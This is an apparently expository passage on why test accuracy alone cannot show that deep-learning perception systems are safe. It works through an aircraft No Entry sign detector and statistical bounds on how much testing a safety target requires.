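# Accuracy metrics as safety evidence for deep-learning systems

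## What an accuracy figure says and what a safety claim needs

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the labelled answer. Developers use it to compare models and to decide when one is good enough to release. When a model helps steer a car, warn a pilot or read an X-ray, they may also cite its accuracy as evidence that the system is safe. A safety claim, however, puts an upper limit on how often the whole system may cause harm under stated conditions. Getting from an accuracy figure to a safety claim takes several steps, and accuracy supplies only part of the information they require.

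### How developers train and test a model

A deep-learning model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Usually, people label a large collection of inputs with the right answers, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the "loss", a measure of the model's errors on those examples, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about the model's performance on new images.

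Developers therefore hold back a test set, labelled examples kept out of training and used to estimate how the model will perform. In *EfficientNet*, a typical case, Tan and Le (2019) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs each labelled with the name of one object. They set aside 25,000 training images to decide when to stop training, and reported results on a separate validation set. They also submitted predictions for 100,000 test images to the benchmark's website as a check. Their largest model scored 84.26% on the validation set and 84.33% on the test images. This close agreement is good evidence of how the model will perform on more photographs from the same source, but no evidence of how it will perform on photographs from a different camera in a different place.

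A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic, so an image that it gets wrong today it will get wrong every time. What, then, is its "probability" of error? Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, places the chance in the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), summed over all possible inputs x

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use. One minus the test accuracy estimates this sum, provided images occur with the same frequencies in the test set as in use. A different mix of inputs gives a different error rate for the same model. The sum also has no term for how much damage each error does.

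### Several scores from one table

Suppose a detector has to decide, for each of 1,000 test images, whether a pedestrian is present, and 100 of the images do contain one. A confusion matrix sorts the results:

| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian present | 90 | 10 |
| No pedestrian | 20 | 880 |

The common metrics are ratios of these four numbers.

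| Metric | What it measures | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Right answers among all images | 970 / 1,000 = 97.0% |
| Precision | Real pedestrians among the model's reports | 90 / 110 = 81.8% |
| Recall | Pedestrians that the model reports | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Pedestrians that the model fails to report | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False alarm rate | Empty images on which it reports a pedestrian | 20 / 900 = 2.2% |

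If a pedestrian detector is tested on 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian, and it makes 10 misses and 20 false alarms, its accuracy is 97.0% and its miss rate is 10%. Another model could reach the same accuracy with 30 misses and no false alarms, for a miss rate of 30%, or with 30 false alarms and no misses, for a miss rate of zero. A model that never reported a pedestrian would still score 90%, because 900 of the images contain no pedestrian.

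The ROC curve and AUROC are also common in papers on medical imaging and driving. Most models produce a score for each image, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a reported pedestrian. Lowering the threshold catches more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under that curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen pedestrian image scores higher than a randomly chosen empty one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing models before the developer chooses a threshold, but a deployed system runs at one threshold, and two models with equal AUROC can have quite different miss rates there.

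Mean average precision is the usual score for detectors that draw boxes around objects. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box by more than a set fraction. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class of object, and these scores are then averaged across classes. With ten classes, average precision for pedestrians could fall by nine points while the other nine classes each rose by one, and the mean would not change.

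### What safety engineers mean by safe

Safety engineers judge safety by the level of risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Harm, in the definitions that the National Academies committee adopts, is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting, and the tolerable level differs between, say, commercial and military flights.

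A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian without braking. A wrong answer from the model can cause a hazard, but it is often harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that meets an unfamiliar road sign requiring drivers to stop. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping.

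The more severe a hazard is, the rarer it has to be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator FAA's guidance for large airplanes, calls hazards "failure conditions" and classes them as "no safety effect", "minor", "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each class has its own safety target, the highest acceptable probability of the failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow minor failures at most once in a thousand flight hours (10⁻³ per hour) and, in the more demanding aircraft category, catastrophic ones at most once in a billion (10⁻⁹). The FAA defines such a rate as an average over the operating life of every airplane of the type. But its fail-safe principle also says that no single failure may be catastrophic, however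 improbable, so an airplane whose survival depended on a model's answer alone would break that rule no matter how accurate the model was.

The target also depends on what other safeguards could prevent the harm. Pai works through the example of a network that detects "No Entry" signs at an airport and alerts the crew of a taxiing aircraft. The pilots' own lookout remains the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classes loss of the alert as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The target for the same network would be much stricter in an aircraft without pilots.

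The unit of a reliability figure also matters. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the probability of failure per demand for protective systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the failure rate per hour for those that act more often or continuously. A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly.

Finally, a safety claim holds only within an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For cars, these include roads, weather and time of day. A safety claim for a vehicle developed for motorways doesn't cover mountain roads. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, contrasts safety engineers' habit of deliberately narrowing the domain with the machine-learning goal of a model that works everywhere.

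A complete safety claim might be that, on motorways in daylight and dry weather, the car fails to brake for a person in its path on at most one occasion in 100,000. An accuracy of 97.0% on a thousand photographs includes almost none of these details.

### The gap between 97% and 10⁻⁹

The National Academies committee illustrates the distance between the two fields with a comparison that does not hold up as arithmetic. The committee writes that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of ImageNet correctly, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, and that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the difference.

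The 97.0% from Tan and Le is a top-5 score, meaning the model names five categories and is counted as right if the correct label is among them. The same model's first guess is right 84.3% of the time. A car has to act on a single answer, so the relevant error on this benchmark is nearly 16%, not 3%. The model also dates from 2019, so it is an odd choice to represent the best of 2025.

The other number has problems too. In aviation 10⁻⁹ is a rate per flight hour, and it belongs to catastrophic failures. For industrial control systems HSE gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate that anyone may claim, which makes it the far end of the scale and hardly a baseline. In its first chapter the National Academies committee attributes the figure to IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems. That standard has four safety integrity levels, and a table from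 Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, shows that the strictest one tolerates up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. (This applies only to systems that act at most once a year, so a car's pedestrian detector cannot borrow it.)

Accuracy is measured per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every error led to a hazard, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would produce 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour, which is 36,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure. In practice, most errors don't lead to a hazard, because the system combines many frames and often several sensors. Without a model of those other parts of the system, nobody can convert 97% accuracy into an hourly hazard rate and compare it with the limit.

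The committee's conclusion still holds because it does not depend on the ratio. Correcting the top-5 score makes the model look worse. If the model gets 3% of 36,000 images wrong, the rest of the system would have to prevent all but about one in a trillion of those errors from causing a catastrophe. The model will not reach the target alone, so engineers have to reach it through the design of the whole system, for example with radar that still works when the camera fails.

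Among the research gaps in the same report, the National Academies committee writes that "generalized performance metrics are not generally sufficient for evaluating safety". One reason is that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate the model by itself, while safety depends on the integrated system in the place where people use it. Another is that a safety metric should track a specific operational outcome, which a benchmark score does not do. In a related numbered finding, the committee says that the models rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events".

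### How much an accuracy figure can count for

Few people argue in print that accuracy is sufficient evidence of safety, but developers treat it that way when they report a high score and move on to deployment. In some settings they are not far wrong. HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If a model took over such a task with a target failure rate of 10⁻² per demand, a few thousand test cases drawn from real operation could provide much of the evidence that it was good enough. The relevant measure would still be the miss rate rather than overall accuracy.

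Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch argue that safety requires sufficient performance across the operating domain, and that average performance on a test set is insufficient evidence of safety. One reason is that standard metrics weight every error equally, although labelling a person as road is far more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck. Pai also sees a role for performance metrics, provided that the metric and its required value are derived from the hazard. A figure that a team chose because other papers report it is not tied to the hazard in this way.

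A more sceptical view is that accuracy carries almost no information about rare harm. If a model fails on every image of a person lying in the road, and such images make up one in 100,000, the fault lowers accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 images would probably contain no such image. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, says in Frueh that machine learning has focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The aviation industry has long been wary of failure probabilities for any software. Pai explains that its assurance guidelines deliberately avoid them and require a more rigorous development process where failures would be more severe.

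Much of this disagreement goes away once the target failure rate is stated. If the target is 10⁻² per demand, a suitable metric on a suitable test set can support much of the safety argument. If it is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the sceptics are right that no headline score can show the target is met, and the model's measured error rate is useful mainly for designing the rest of the system. Low accuracy can rule a model out at any target.

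### The order of checks

The National Academies committee lists eight steps in a functional safety assessment, starting with hazard analysis and risk assessment and ending with monitoring and certification. Testing comes sixth. An assessor who receives an accuracy figure has to put it back into that sequence, and so begins with questions that the test results cannot answer:

1. Name the hazard, its severity and the operating domain, and state the safety target with its unit.
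2. Derive from the target the error rate that the model must meet, on the metric that tracks the hazard.
3. Work out whether the test set is large enough to show a rate that low.
4. Break the errors down by subgroup, for instance cyclists at night.
5. Compare the test data with the inputs that the system meets in use.
6. Alter inputs in ways that should leave the right answer alone, such as dimming the light, and count how often the model's answer changes.
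7. Examine any claim that the tests cover the model's behaviour or that a formal proof does.
8. Test the safeguards and the whole system, and judge the assurance case, the structured argument that ties the evidence to the claim.

The early checks need little more than the documents and a calculator. If the target is one failure in a million demands and the test set holds 5,000 images, the third check shows that even a perfect score would not be enough to support the target. The assessor can then send the evidence back before anyone alters any images.

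## Deriving the error rate the model must meet

The first two checks on that list turn a hazard into an error rate for the model. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, carries out both for a detector that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs, and calculates that the system would still meet its safety target if the network missed the sign in one image out of ten. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the misses are independent, which they are not in real camera images.

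### From the hazard to a target

A camera on the front of the aircraft films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. When the network detects one in enough images, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The alert guards against two hazards: entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, and straying onto a road. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

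The derivation starts from the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a similar detector, also rates failures as minor while the pilot keeps full control, but assigns the detector to one of the two strictest development assurance levels if it helps to steer an autonomous aircraft. Anyone who uses the network for a new purpose therefore has to derive the error rate again.

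Outside aviation there may be no table of targets to start from. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) covers an underwater robot that must keep a safe distance from the assets around it. The paper proposes comparing the robot with the average performance of human divers or remote operators, but statistics on that performance may be lacking.

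Once there is a target, a fault tree divides it among the parts of the system. The tree works down from the failure condition to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough, their probabilities add up (very nearly, if they are small). If several have to happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided that the failures are independent. The sign detector is a single chain of camera, network, controller and cockpit display, and a fault in any of them can spoil the alert, so each part gets only a share of the 10⁻³ target.

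The shares come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same system. They assumed an average flight of four hours, for which 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, and allotted a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, but because the halving spreads one flight's allowance over two signs, it works as a limit per sign, which allows the detector to miss one sign in 5,000.

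Pai also corrects the earlier tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, as if some equipment had stopped working. An alert can be missing while every component works, because the network did not recognise the sign. A self-test that looks for broken equipment would not detect this failure.

### From the target to a miss rate

The alert must come early enough for the aircraft to stop. The design assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot who reacts in three seconds, braking at 6 m/s², and a maximum detection range of 85 metres. The aircraft therefore covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which to detect the sign. The network receives 12 images in this window, and the software confirms a sign if at least 6 of them, not necessarily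 consecutive, contain a detection.

The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. Suppose that every image has the same miss rate p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i misses from the 12 images. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

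| Miss rate per image | Signs not confirmed | Within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Just |
| 15% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | No |

The failure rate climbs steeply with the miss rate because it takes seven misses to cause a failure. Doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% makes failures nearly 80 times as frequent. Pai puts the highest tolerable miss rate at about 12.4% and, to leave a margin, requires no more than 10% in testing, which is equivalent to a recall of at least 90%.

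This is the strongest argument for using a performance metric as safety evidence. The 90% recall requirement follows from the hazard through steps an assessor can trace, even though the figure is low compared with published benchmark scores. Engineers can recalculate it if an airport has more signs or the pilots react more slowly. Regulators want this kind of link between hazard and metric. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA tells applicants to record the safety requirements for the machine-learning part of a system, including performance and reliability. Pai points out that the paper does not explain how to derive those requirements from a safety target.

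The choice of formula makes some difference, though far less than the assumption of independence. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified here, and arrived at a miss rate of up to 0.19 with a rule requiring 5 detections in 12. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with the same rule leaves 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs unconfirmed, twice the limit.

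### When misses come together

The same camera takes all 12 images of the sign within about a second, so if the sun is low behind the sign in the first image, it is still there in the twelfth. The network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, so it will often give the same answer for all 12.

Suppose that one sign in a thousand is so faded that the network never detects it, and that the network misses each of the other signs in 10% of images, independently. Recall falls only from 90% to 0.999 × 90%, or 89.9%, but the share of signs that the system fails to confirm rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻³, which is five times the target. If the miss rate for the other signs stays at 10%, the target allows only about 1.5 signs in 10,000 that the network never detects.

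This can happen even when the network detects every sign some of the time. In the third row below, it misses a small group of signs half the time, perhaps because of glare.

| How the misses fall | Recall per image | Signs not confirmed | Multiple of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, in 10% of images | 90% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.1% of signs never seen, the rest missed in 10% of images | 89.9% | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
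| 2% of signs missed in half their images, the rest in 9.2% | 90% | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 39 |
| 10% of signs never seen, the rest never missed | 90% | 0.1 | 500 |

The same recall can produce very different rates of unconfirmed signs. At a recall of 90%, the network misses an average of 1.2 of the 12 images of each sign. If every sign had one or two misses, the system would confirm them all. If every sign with any misses had exactly seven, the fewest that cause a failure, 1.2 / 7 or 17% of signs would go unconfirmed. A recall of 90% is compatible with any rate from 0 to 17%. To guarantee the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ whatever the pattern of misses, the miss rate would have to be at most 7/12 of that target, which means a recall of 99.988%.

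A stricter target makes the problem clearer. If the same allocation starts from the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the limit per sign becomes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 1.6% per image would meet that limit, which would mean trusting a detector with 98.4% recall to prevent the loss of an airplane. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures rules this out, because failures that nobody can show to be independent count as a single failure.

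Pai acknowledges in Section 6, on threats to validity, that the images form a correlated series and that the independence condition "is not met". The paper argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, because random misses lie somewhere between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. It also argues that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements. To verify them, engineers must test with real, correlated image sequences and check all ten requirements, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

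The argument from construction fails because of the faded signs. If the network misses the readable signs in 9.9% of images instead of 10%, its recall is 90.01% and it passes the recall requirement, but it still fails on five times as many signs as the target allows. The argument about verification holds, but it means the proof must rest on something other than recall. The requirement on whole signs protects the aircraft, and the evidence for meeting it is a count of complete approaches on which the software failed to confirm the sign. Each approach yields 12 images but only one such result, so this evidence takes much more data (the amount is calculated in the next section). Recall is still useful as a design figure, since a team can measure it early and a detector well short of 90% is unlikely to pass the full test.

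The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that the scene contains nothing that looks like a No Entry sign. It considers only approaches where a sign is present, so it excludes false alarms. Pai concedes that leaving out false alarms and misread signs makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

Because the derivation leaves out false alarms, loosening the confirmation rule appears to have no drawback. With a rule of 5 detections in 12, the formula would permit a miss rate of about 17%, whereas a rule of 7 in 12 would permit only about 8%. A team whose detector falls short could therefore pass by requiring fewer detections, but that would also make it easier for some other red sign to trigger the alert. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier edition of its safety guidance, warns that excessive false warnings can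 be more hazardous than no warning at all. A full derivation would need a second limit, on false alarms per taxi operation, and a detection threshold that satisfies both limits.

Finally, the calculation takes the mix of inputs as fixed, although an airline may later add a snowy destination.

### Why conventional software gets no failure probability

Pai gives the network a failure probability in the fault tree, whereas aviation practice includes only hardware failures there. Pumps and relays wear out, and engineers can count how many of a thousand identical units fail in a year. A software error, however, is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The FAA explained in 1988 that its probability methods did not directly apply to software because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. The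 US military's system safety standard, as quoted on LDRA's website, similarly describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may also be impossible, so aviation standards rely on levels of rigour in development. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more reviews and tests, and more independence between the people who write the software and those who check it. Meeting these requirements gives grounds for thinking that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes, but it does not yield a failure rate.

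Those grounds are weaker for a neural network. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do this for one of a network's millions of parameters. A team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that misses faded signs. The safety argument therefore needs a measure of how often the network is wrong, which brings probability back into it.

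Khlaaf (2023) disputes this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that fault trees and other hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI because they assume random failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. Khlaaf considers measuring them as if they were random technically infeasible, and unhelpful because it does not uncover the design problem. The faded signs support the last point. The engineers might learn from a failure rate of 10⁻³ that they have missed the target, but not that they should collect more pictures of old paint.

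Khlaaf's further objection, that machine-learning models behave non-deterministically, does not apply to a fixed image classifier. A harder question is whether a deterministic model can have a failure probability at all. Pai answers that the randomness comes from the inputs, which is an old idea in software reliability. A pioneer interviewed for *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) gives the same answer to the many experts who believed that software fails deterministically, and *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) bases its model of software on it. The dispute has still carried over to machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists probabilistic assessment as "main challenge #1", because safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often define the same terms differently.

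For a single demand, the reliability engineers have the better argument, and "one sign in 5,000" is a meaningful claim. Determinism becomes an obstacle when an analyst multiplies probabilities. Pai compares the 6-of-12 rule to a voting gate, the part of a fault tree that represents several components of which a certain number must work. Twelve pumps wear out independently, but twelve images of one sign all go through the same network and are subject to the same weaknesses. An assessor can therefore accept a failure rate measured on whole signs while rejecting one calculated from single images.

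Aviation's draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contains both ways of thinking. In slides from August 2025, the joint committee writing it treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, with no probability attached. On the same slide, it equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The first issue avoids the hardest cases by covering only models that have stopped learning, and only up to level C, the level for major failure conditions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that EASA's proposed rules also begin with a limit on how critical an AI system may be. The draft standard's limit allows the No Entry alert, which is a minor function, but excludes the detector that would need only 98.4% recall to prevent a catastrophe.

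## Working out what the test set can rule out

The sign detector may miss at most one No Entry sign in 5,000. Showing that it meets this target requires counting whole approaches to signs. The number of approaches needed depends on the upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with a test result at a stated confidence. An assessor compares this bound with the target because the measured error rate may be low by luck.

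### A test without errors

Suppose that a system has an unknown error rate p and that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions of use. The system gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run without errors would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

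Because ln(0.05) is −2.996, the bound is close to 3/n for all but very small tests. After 100 cases without an error, for example, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. The number of error-free cases needed for a target bound p is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the sign detector's limit) | 14,978 |
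| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion |

The sign detector therefore needs 14,978 approaches without a failure, or about 7,500 flights at two signs each. A perfect score on 5,000 images rules out only error rates above 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times a target of one failure in a million.

Only test cases that could reveal a given type of error count towards the sample size for estimating its rate. If 100 of 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian and the system makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.3% for the overall error rate but 2.95% for the rate of missed pedestrians.

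*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% confidence level measures how severely the test challenges an unreliable system. If a company submitted 100 systems whose error rates were all just above the limit, about five would pass. The confidence level does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting its target.

The same test also rejects many good systems. A sign detector that fails on one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 14,978 approaches without a failure. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance would be only 74%. A team that expects a few failures should plan a larger test.

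### A test with errors

The standard method for a test with k errors is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning. The bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

With k = 0 this is the formula above. Each error raises the number of cases needed to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁴:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed | Measured error rate |
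| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 29,956 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 47,400, it gives itself two chances to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

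The pedestrian detector's 10 misses in 100 give a measured miss rate of 10%, but the upper bound is 16.4%. To show a miss rate below 12.4%, the maximum per-image rate derived for the sign detector, a developer would need about 540 independent images if the measured rate stayed at 10%.

Pai arrives at a much larger number for the sign detector, 26,393 independent samples, using Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that a measured rate lies more than a tolerance ε away from the true one:

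P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the 10% required in testing and the tolerable 12.4%, and allows a probability of 10⁻³. These settings are stricter than 95% confidence over the full gap, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from the inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity whatever its distribution and so does not account for a rate near 10% varying less from sample to sample than a rate near 50%. Pai calls the result pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 samples with the same settings.

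Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for rare errors, because the n it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/p. Ruling out an error rate of 10⁻⁴ after a test without errors would take about 150 million cases with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 29,956 with the exact formula.

The samples also have to be independent, but the 12 images of one sign are not. Pai's figure would therefore require 26,393 different signs. That is more than the 14,978 failure-free approaches needed to test the actual safety target, so the team would do better to test whole approaches from the start.

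### Targets beyond the reach of testing

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-error formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test case. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

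A larger fleet would take less time, and 2,500 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six months. But testing with that many cars exposes the public to the risk, and the calculation holds only if nobody changes the software during the test. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

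The problem is harder in aviation. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

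Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Another way is to run the tests faster than real time. This helps with a system that receives one input a day, but it helps less with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more every second.

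Another approach is to use the majority output of three separately written programs. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't establish independence at these levels, because if two versions failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

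Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of running another t hours. Even odds of running for a billion hours therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing. If the observer wants a median life of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, almost all the confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test.

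None of this makes the 10⁻⁹ requirement unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Other writers have often cited the 1993 article for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never stated one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. They add that fast computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then is whether the test equipment works and checks the answers correctly. For a vision model, collecting 30,000 independent, carefully labelled cases is a large but manageable project,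 while collecting three billion is not feasible.

### Starting from prior confidence

If testing alone cannot support a strict target, an assessor may want to count other evidence, such as a simple safety mechanism that engineers have verified by conventional means. Bayesian inference allows this, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. When a test shows few or no failures, the result also depends heavily on the prior the assessor chose.

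Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot lie. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a test without failures and a claim that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, this worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The confidence after n cases is then:

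θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. The last column below applies the same formula to the sign detector, again with a goal a hundred times stricter than the limit.

| Starting point | Miles without a death | Approaches without a missed sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-error formula, no prior | 275 million | about 15,000 |
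| 90% sure that the system meets the goal | 69 million | about 3,800 |
| 10% sure that the system meets the goal | 476 million | about 26,000 |

The second row requires fewer miles mainly because the assessor was already 90% confident before driving began, so the test only has to add five percentage points. If the assessor had started at 95%, the formula would require no driving. On these assumptions, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

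The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation results, or a verified safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning. Another possible source is the developer's track record, for which Littlewood and Strigini give a formula. For someone who starts from ignorance, the probability that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight similar systems, all known to have met the goal. No developer has such a record for a neural network on its own with a goal of about one death in ten billion miles.

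### One failure, and what kind

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows each manoeuvre the car plans or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The assessor starts out 90% sure that these errors together occur in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that their rate is below some higher limit.

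In the first scenario the monitor makes no errors, so the number of decisions needed is the same whether or not the log records error types.

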